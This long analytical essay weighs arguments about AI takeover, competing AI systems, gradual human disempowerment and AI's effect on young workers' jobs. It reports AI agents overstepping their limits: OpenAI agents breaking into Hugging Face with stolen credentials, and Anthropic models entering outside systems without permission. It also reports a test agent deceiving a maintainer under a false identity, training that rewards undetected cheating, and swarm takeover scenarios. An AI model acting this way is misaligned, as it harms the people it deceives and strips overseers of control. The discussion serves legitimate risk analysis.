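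But developers choose to keep the weights fixed, and they could change that. They can already collect records of what released copies did and train the next version on them, which amounts to shared learning with a delay of weeks or months. If AI systems came to run their own training, as step 1 suggests they might, they would also have access to the wide channel.

### Why the same weights need not mean the same aim

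Even copies that share everything they learn might not have the same aims. A model's behaviour depends on both its weights and the text it is given. Two copies of one model can play chess against each other, or negotiate for a buyer and a seller, and each will try to beat the other. Amodei describes a future data centre running millions of copies of one model, with some working separately on unrelated tasks and others cooperating as human colleagues do. In both cases the copies get their aims from their instructions.

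A takeover by many copies also requires an aim that training has put into the weights and that stays the same whatever instructions a copy is given. The kind of aim also matters. If every copy aims for as many paperclips as possible in the world, to use Bostrom's example, the copies are natural allies, because a paperclip made by one counts for all of them. But if each copy aims to keep itself running, they are rivals for the same computers, even though they share an aim.

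Identical copies of an AI would have some advantages as conspirators, because each could predict fairly well what the others would do and they would all share the same flaws. It therefore matters whether a bad tendency shows up everywhere or only in certain situations, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the two cases separately. Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. The report rates severe hidden misalignment that is "pervasive" as very unlikely in the models it covers. If it did exist, however, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

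### Amodei's warning about a swarm

Amodei concedes that the break-in at Hugging Face is easy to dismiss, since no one was hurt and it did little economic damage. He was alarmed that OpenAI's agents attacked a target nobody had given them and behaved, in his words, as a "fanatically devoted collective". His warning that a swarm might take over the internet within six to twelve months draws on this incident and on several claims about the future.

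| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Agents worked together to attack a target that had nothing to do with their task | It happened |
| AI is improving much faster than before, mainly because AI is helping to build AI | METR's estimate supports this for Anthropic, with wide uncertainty |
| In 6–12 months a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet | Amodei's extrapolation from the pace of progress |
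| Such a swarm would be about as badly misaligned as the one in the incident | An assumption, which better training could make false |
| The damage would keep growing after that | An extrapolation, on the condition that AI grows more powerful without adequate safeguards |

The argument depends mostly on the third claim, and the incident alone can't support it. Agents that get into one company's systems have shown that they will do something nobody authorised, but not that they could keep control of millions of computers while every government and security firm in the world tried to remove them.

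Amodei's claim that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI is better supported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its own models got into outside organisations' systems without permission. A search of roughly 481 million records found no others as serious. In all four, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. The cases are therefore weak evidence that the models were willing to harm real people, but good evidence that companies can lose track of what their agents are doing.

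Taking over the internet would also fall short of what the single-controller fear describes. Amodei is thinking of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely, in this case by AI, and he puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be one of the most expensive disasters in history, but people could recover from it. To gain lasting control over human affairs, the swarm would have to use its control of computers to gain control of governments, which again depends on step 3.

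### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by this he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This definition allows for several AI systems in charge, so it is a little broader than the fear of a single controlling AI.

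Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that the risk of takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of takeover within three years near 50% if the companies fail to act. These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against, so the reasons behind them matter more than the percentages.

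His main reason is how companies train AI. People or automated graders score a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to score higher. An answer that only looks right to the grader earns the same score as one that is right, so training can reward cheating that the grader misses. His example, reported by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, is a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. In the test, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the project's maintainer stood in the way, the agent used a false identity to argue that the code was acceptable.

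In the example, an AI deceived a real person to complete a task. This fits step 4 well, because nobody wanted the task done that way. It is weaker evidence for a takeover, because the agent was pursuing a goal that people had given it for one test and showed no sign of a lasting ambition. Christiano worries about the same habit appearing in systems that are much better than people at almost everything. The surest way for such a system to get a high score, or whatever else it had come to pursue, might be to take control away from the people who score it.

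Christiano's scenario starts inside an AI company. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of the company's own agents gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrow the US government. Christiano also thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop others from stealing a powerful model or the methods for building it. This partly undercuts step 2, since a lead that others can steal may not last long. But he thinks weak security makes things worse, because a company that found its models going wrong could no longer end the danger by stopping its own work.

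### What METR concluded about current models

METR has also looked at how dangerous existing models are. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

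A second review came out in November, alongside the assessment of research speed. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe by speeding up AI research, but considers it plausible that they had already passed the point at which Anthropic's policy calls for an early warning.

None of this contradicts Christiano, who is talking about models that don't exist yet, but it does count against the view that the models of mid-2026 were close to taking over. A judgement about July's models goes out of date as capability grows, and METR estimates that capability at Anthropic is now growing about twice as fast as it used to. To stay reassured, people would need evidence that more capable models won't try to take control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that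 nobody has a settled way to measure this. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to pass the tests.

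## Would many competing AI systems keep people in control?

The takeover argument depends on one developer getting so far ahead that nobody can stop its AI. If rivals stay close, an AI that tried to seize control would face others about as capable, along with the people who run them. Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given reasons to doubt that a single controller will emerge, though they picture quite different futures. Even if they are right, a world of competing AI systems might still escape human control without any one system ruling it.

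### Hanson's side of the 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI project could quickly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find the right design, after which the AI could improve itself. Hanson asked readers what evidence they would want before investing in an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools were supposedly so good at improving one another that it would soon take over much of the world economy.

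Hanson compared UberTool with a real case, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California. In 1968 the laboratory demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and shared on-screen editing. Engelbart planned to use each improved tool to build better ones, much as UberTool would. The tools were years ahead of their time, but the laboratory never dominated the computer industry, because other people combined its ideas with their own. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way.

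Yudkowsky answered in the post *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that a better mouse does not improve its inventor's brain, whereas an AI that improved itself would get better at making further improvements. He and Hanson resumed the argument in 2017, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw a simple method overtaking centuries of human skill almost at once. Hanson replied that Go is an unusually tidy problem and a poor guide to the rest of the world.

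Hanson and Yudkowsky have both been partly right since then. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to write common-sense facts into a database by hand, but today's models come from a general training method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. However, training a leading model takes enormous amounts of data, computing power and money, so no small team does it alone. Competitors have also matched most big advances within months, as Hanson expected.

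### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early writing on nanotechnology, argued that very advanced AI need not be one agent with goals of its own. People could instead use a large collection of AI services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and then stop.

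This would apply to AI research too. One service might propose new model designs, another prepare training data and a third test the results. Together they could speed up AI development enormously, so the acceleration that Yudkowsky feared could occur across an industry without any single system rewriting itself. People could also have separately trained services check each other's work.

Drexler claimed only that nobody would need to build a dangerous agent to get the benefits of superintelligence, not that such agents were impossible. The usual objection is that people will build agents anyway, because keeping a person involved in every task is slow and expensive. The writer Gwern Branwen had made this argument in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and companies' enthusiasm for agents suggests that Branwen was right about the incentive.

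The present still resembles Drexler's picture in other ways. A single general model now does jobs that Drexler expected specialised services to do, but most copies of it get a limited task and stop when they finish. The break-in at Hugging Face shows the weakness of relying on such limits, because OpenAI's agents also had a limited task and went far outside it.

### Why capability might not bring power

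Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning methods into products and the still slower work of getting people and organisations to use those products well.

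Electricity is one of their examples. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. In medicine, they point to an AI tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this are a good reason for hospitals to adopt AI cautiously.

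Narayanan and Kapoor argue against an AI takeover by distinguishing capability from power. An AI can be brilliant at planning and still have no money, machinery or legal authority unless people provide them. People can limit a system's permissions, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to be this kind of supervision. They also think companies have reason to keep AI under control, because an unreliable system is bad for business.

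I find this argument persuasive for hospitals and factories, but less so for AI companies. They adopt new models almost immediately, and Paul Christiano's takeover scenario starts inside an AI company, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent it. An AI can also acquire power that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they used stolen credentials. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still expect people and organisations to set the pace.

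### How close are the rivals?

Open-weight models offer a way to test Hanson's claim that rivals stay close, because anyone with enough hardware can run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

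This gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. As a competitor, Moonshot was 52 days behind, because *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that its customers could already use the model on 23 October.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This may be because developers can tune a model to public questions, which would make open models look closer to the leaders than they are.

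How much a lead of three months matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose capability were a single number, and the leader and the follower both doubled it at the same steady rate. The leader's advantage would then be:

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Advantage with a three-month lead | Advantage with a nine-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven months | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
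| Three months | 2 times | 8 times |
| One month | 8 times | 512 times |

These doubling times are illustrative, and capability is not really one number. A model can be well ahead of a rival at mathematics but only level with it at writing, and even overall rankings differ. Kimi was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, but led by 55 points to 53 in the ranking Willison cites, by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It is hard to say what "eight times as capable" means, let alone whether it would be enough to defeat everyone else.

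Still, the calculation shows why a stable gap is only somewhat reassuring. Rivals could stay three months behind while the leader's advantage grew from slight to very large. They might also fall further behind, because a company can keep its best model to itself and use it to speed up its own research. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private, and unreleased models matter most for a takeover that starts inside a company.

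The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will stay in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. But a leading company also has closed rivals. In October, Artificial Analysis gave the same score to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On the public evidence, Hanson's prediction has held up well so far. It would be in doubt if one company started improving much faster than the others and kept the results to itself.

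### Would the rivals be independent?

A rival AI is a useful check only if it doesn't fail in the same way at the same time. *Artificial Hivemind* gives some reason to worry that it might, because it found that different models tend to answer alike. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models could be told apart, using requests from a collection of 26,070 that real users had made to a chatbot. For each request, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had produced them. On average, the 50 answers came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answers.

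Schaeffer and colleagues point out that if the models were completely interchangeable, 50 answers would come from about 22 of them, so eight is some way short of that. They also object that nobody collected human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and a group of human writers might well do the same. Rewording the request made the models' answers more varied on most measures, which suggests that some of the sameness is easy to reduce.

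Shared mistakes matter more here than shared metaphors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had AI agents bet on the answers to 50 questions and measured how often copies of the same model were wrong together. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.68, where 0 means that one agent's mistakes tell us nothing about another's and 1 means that they always make the same ones. A standard formula converts this into the number of truly independent forecasters that a group is worth:

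independent forecasters = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, the result is about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, while one agent alone was right 70.2%. That difference is within the margin of error, so there is no evidence that the nine extra copies improved accuracy.

Using different companies' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. But correlating errors can make forecasters look more alike than they are. If two people who have never met both say that an event has a 50% chance, they will always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

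Jo (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the questions. But if 70% of the questions were easy enough for any model and the rest were too hard for any model, they would both be right or both be wrong on every question, even if neither had influenced the other. Whether models agree "too much" therefore depends on how much agreement we should have expected.

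These studies make it plausible that AI systems share blind spots, which is a serious problem for any plan to have one model watch another. None of them tested whether rival systems would pursue the same goals or help each other take power. Similar mistakes could make a coordinated takeover harder, since the systems would all overlook the same obstacle.

Independent AIs might also make deals with one another at our expense. In a 2009 post, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that people should care more about whether machines live under the same laws as they do than about whether machines share their values. AIs that traded with one another would need secure contracts and property, and confiscating what humans own would put those rules in doubt. This argument depends on the AIs being unable to agree on an exception for human property. Human societies with elaborate property law have often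 taken land from people who were too weak to defend it, while still enforcing the law for everyone else.

### Losing control without a single controller

In 2019 Christiano published *What Failure Looks Like*, a blog post about a slower kind of catastrophe than the one described in the 2026 interviews. The first half is about goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, raising profits or persuading people. Training can make AI very good at these, but preventing crime, producing real value and helping people find out what is true are much harder to measure. As AI does more of society's work, the measured results keep improving but reflect less and less of what people care about. Eventually people can no longer fix the problem, because they depend on the same systems for information about how things are going.

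The second half is about AI systems that learn to seek influence because it helps them score well. Many separate systems could do this without a common plan. They would behave well while that served them, until a war or another shock caused several to fail at once and the failures spread. Unlike the first half, which requires only badly chosen targets, this one still involves machines seeking power.

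In a 2021 post, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, described how "multipolar" failure, meaning failure in a world with many centres of power, could happen without any power-seeking. In his main story, companies automate their management one job at a time. Firms that keep human managers are slower and lose business to firms that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in ways too fast and complicated for regulators to follow, until they use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

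Critch argues that competition would produce this result whichever firms took part. If one company made its AI perfectly safe but slower, a less careful company would take its place. Christiano replied in the comments that the story still required the AI to fail its owners, because an AI that truly served a company's shareholders would warn them that they were about to run out of water and help them do something about it. I think Christiano is right about shareholders who can act together, but a warning is less useful to someone whose rivals will carry on anyway.

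Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning beyond companies. They argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run them. People have some control through voting and consumer choice, and some because nothing gets made, written or enforced without them. As AI takes over these roles, people lose that second kind of control. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, stresses that this could happen even if researchers prevented AI from scheming against us.

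*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event ends or cripples humanity, from "accumulative" risk. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses, that weaken society's ability to recover until an event it could once have absorbed causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling CNN in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from existential ones and not as "existentially serious". If accumulative risk is real, Hinton's contrast is too sharp, because the harms Gebru studies could contribute to a catastrophe.

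Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar idea into three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, surveillance and lower wages.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will be great enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Disinformation, for example, would be more dangerous during an epidemic, when people need reliable medical advice. Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI has the limitless ambition of Bostrom's paperclip maker. The model is useful for the question of competing systems because it describes how things could go wrong in the conditions expected by critics of the single-controller fear.

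Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out ways AI might help. For instance, better AI defences could outweigh better cyberattacks. The third claim is the hardest to support, because societies have recovered from wars, epidemics and depressions that struck together. Slow harms are also difficult to trace to a cause. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, or the person may be using it because they were already isolated.

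### From lost jobs to lost political leverage

The argument about gradual disempowerment is easier to judge by following one chain of events. Kulveit and colleagues connect the loss of work to the loss of political influence roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most paid work, so employers need far fewer of them.
2. Wages shrink as a share of national income, and more of the income goes to whoever owns the AI.
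3. Governments collect less from taxes on workers and come to depend on taxing AI companies.
4. AI also takes over much of the work of officials, police and soldiers, so governments no longer need large numbers of people to cooperate with them.
5. A strike or a refusal to pay taxes now costs the government little, and it gains less by educating its citizens or keeping them healthy.
6. People may still have the vote, but they have lost most of what made it costly to ignore them. The AI companies have gained influence and can press for policies that speed up the first step.

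This process can happen without anyone planning a coup, even if the AI does exactly what its owners ask. It might be hard to reverse because the last step feeds back into the first.

The evidence gets weaker along the chain. There are some early signs of fewer job openings for young workers, but nothing close to what the first step requires. For the later steps, Kulveit and colleagues make a comparison with "rentier states", which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. These governments may have less reason to listen to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found support for this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no such effect overall.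 Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one.

Norway also suggests an objection to the third step. The income still exists after wages fall, so a government could tax the owners of AI and pay the money to everyone. Whether it would do so depends on when people demand it. While employers and governments still need people, people have the leverage to get a share of the proceeds written into law, and perhaps into the constitution. This would be much harder after the fifth step.

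Pensioners are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but are still among the most influential groups in many democracies because they vote. But they live in states that depend on other people's labour, and they have children and former colleagues who would object if a government cut them off. We have no example of a democracy that could do without the work of almost all its people, so this case doesn't give either side much support.

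In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more generally that the feedback loops described by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh only ever make matters worse, as if people would watch their own decline without reacting. Jedlička expects organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

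He also doubts that events would take the same course everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. To be global and permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, disempowerment would have to overcome very different institutions. They would probably answer that countries which hold back will fall behind economically and militarily, so competition will push states to adopt AI, as it pushes firms in Critch's story.

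I think Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios leave out too much politics, but his examples of resistance are only partly encouraging. The machine-breakers lost, and he acknowledges that their direct impact was short-lived. Resistance also works best early in the process, when workers can still cause disruption by withdrawing their labour. Jedlička himself thinks AI could divide societies into hostile blocs that fight over it, possibly before the technology is advanced enough to take over anything.

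### Handing over decisions on purpose

People might also give up control because they think AI would use it better. This became a public dispute in November 2026, when Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

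Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

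There is a reasonable case for handing some decisions to AI. If an AI diagnoses an illness more accurately than any doctor, insisting on the doctor's judgement will lead to avoidable deaths. Deferring to a better judge also doesn't necessarily mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference as a problem only when it leads to harms such as a distorted view of reality or value judgements that aren't really the person's own.

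Amodei's distinction is clear for cars and for world government, but most of the difficult cases lie in between. Deciding who gets a welfare payment, setting an interest rate and advising a minister on a war are all tasks. A government could have a good reason to give each of these to AI and still end up with AI governing society, although nobody had voted for that. Competition would make this more likely, since a country or company that kept people in charge might fall behind one that didn't. Whether people could take back control of the decision may be a more useful test than the size of the task. They could do so only if someone still knew how to make the decision and the AI had no means of stopping them.

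## How far has AI cost people their jobs?

Gradual disempowerment would begin with employers needing far fewer people. Economists have so far found no fall in total employment that they can trace to AI. Employers in several countries have cut back on hiring young people for work AI does well, but how much of this AI has caused is disputed.

### Job losses, exposure and forecasts

News stories about AI and jobs use several kinds of number that are easy to confuse. One is measured loss, a count of jobs that people have lost. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement related to AI. Jeffrey Dixon, the sociologist who commissioned the survey, describes himself as an AI pessimist and was surprised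 by the result. However, workers don't always know why they lost a job, and the survey couldn't count jobs that employers never advertised.

Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts announced in 2025, or less than 5%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that tracks such announcements. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. The redundancies that employers attribute to AI are mainly in finance and IT.

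Exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, then ask people or a language model to rate them. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* that about 4.5 million French employees are in the most exposed jobs and 63% of them are women. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff rank highest. These employees have not necessarily lost anything. A translator who works twice as fast might lose half the work or gain customers who couldn't afford one before.

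Genre and Parpais report that French firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

The most widely discussed studies measure employment or hiring but use exposure ratings to decide which jobs to compare, so they don't quite fit any of these categories.

### What "19% below their peers" means

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. By June 2026, employment of these young workers in the more exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed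 jobs since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

This does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Suppose employers started with 100 young workers in each kind of job. The study's figures then give:

| Jobs | November 2022 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More exposed to AI | 100 | 89 |
| Less exposed to AI | 100 | 110 |

If the exposed jobs had grown as fast as the other jobs, the number of young people in them would have risen from 100 to 110. It fell to 89 instead, which is 19% below 110. Employment in the exposed jobs therefore fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% gap comes from growth in the other jobs.

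Employers didn't necessarily dismiss those 11 people either. Most people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 were over 25 by June 2026, so they had left the age group whether or not they kept their jobs. The number of workers in that group falls if employers hire fewer young people to replace them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at hiring and departures separately, they found that employers had hired fewer. Since 2022, young workers' likelihood of leaving their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed jobs as in others.

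The study found no widespread job loss. Total employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of jobs it grew by about 4%. Older workers in exposed jobs kept pace with their peers. Using data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, the researchers also found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand Claude whole tasks. They found no similar pattern in occupations where people mainly use it for help. This is some evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why a general hiring slump would follow how people use Claude.

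Unemployment figures are more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a US government survey for June to August 2026 and found that unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change this. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed but doesn't appear in payroll records as a programmer.

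### Could something else explain the gap?

Several changes besides AI could have hurt young office workers. American interest rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom at about the same time. Employers may also have moved work abroad after learning to manage people remotely.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations, mostly by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Without any adjustment, young people's employment did about 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed.

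| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rates | Adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to them | Still about 18 points |
| Over-hiring by technology companies | Leave out computer jobs, then technology firms | Little change |
| Remote work and offshoring | Look only at jobs that people can't easily do remotely, such as bank teller | Exposed jobs still did worse |
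| Disrupted education during the pandemic | Adjust for the share of workers with degrees | Falls to about 9 points |

The last result is the hardest to interpret. Adjusting for degrees may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. But graduates may also be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the lower, adjusted figure is the better estimate.

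The researchers make a good case that employers were not only correcting for over-hiring. Jobs exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had lost that advantage and were back to roughly their 2018–2019 position. A correction should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

The sample is a bigger worry, because it contains few very small firms. In the government's American Community Survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The national gap may therefore be much smaller than the headline figure, although this comparison stops in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early signs and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

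Comparing firms gives slightly better evidence of whether AI has caused job losses. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used the résumés of 62 million American workers to compare firms that advertised for people to introduce generative AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopting firms, mainly because they slowed hiring, while senior employment hardly changed. Higher interest rates affect both groups of firms, so they can't easily explain the difference. But firms don't adopt AI at random, and some adopters may have been planning to employ fewer juniors anyway.

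The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for disruption across the whole workforce by tracking how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. In October 2025 it reported that the mix was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet was spreading, and that this shift had begun before ChatGPT was released. A measure this broad could easily miss a problem confined to people in their early twenties, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

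### Evidence from France, Sweden and Canada

French hiring shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026). Hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's report on the study, *IA générative*. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

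The number of young people leaving permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, employers need fewer replacements, so hiring can fall a lot without the number of jobs falling. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

Comparing jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed ones removes the effect of a slowdown that hits both equally, but not the effect of one that hits office work harder than other work. France seems to have had a general slowdown, since PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that job advertisements there fell at every level of exposure between 2024 and 2025.

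A Swedish study uses official records for the whole workforce up to June 2025. It compares workers at the same employer, so the result can't come from workers in occupations exposed to AI being employed by struggling companies. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones. Magnus Lodefalk, one of the study's economists, attributes this partly to AI, but the study links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

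In Canada, the evidence points more strongly to causes other than AI for the fall in youth hiring. A Statistics Canada study found little sign that AI was responsible, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The news site Head Topics reported in November 2026 that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Many young Canadians work as cashiers or shelf stockers, and *The Weakest Link*, a study of the country's youth labour market, found that vacancies for such entry-level jobs had recently fallen more sharply than others. Chatbots can't do physical work such as stocking shelves, so AI is an unlikely explanation for much of that drop.

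In an earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the post-pandemic recovery, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

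The Bank of Canada found that the gap in job-finding rates between the unemployed workers least and most exposed to AI widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, The Logic reports. The two groups lost or left jobs at almost the same rate. The bank's researchers caution that these are early signals and don't establish that AI alone caused the change.

### Pay, monitoring and data labelling

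Missing out on a first job can lower a person's earnings for years. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. Young people shut out of jobs exposed to AI might suffer similarly, though it is too early to know.

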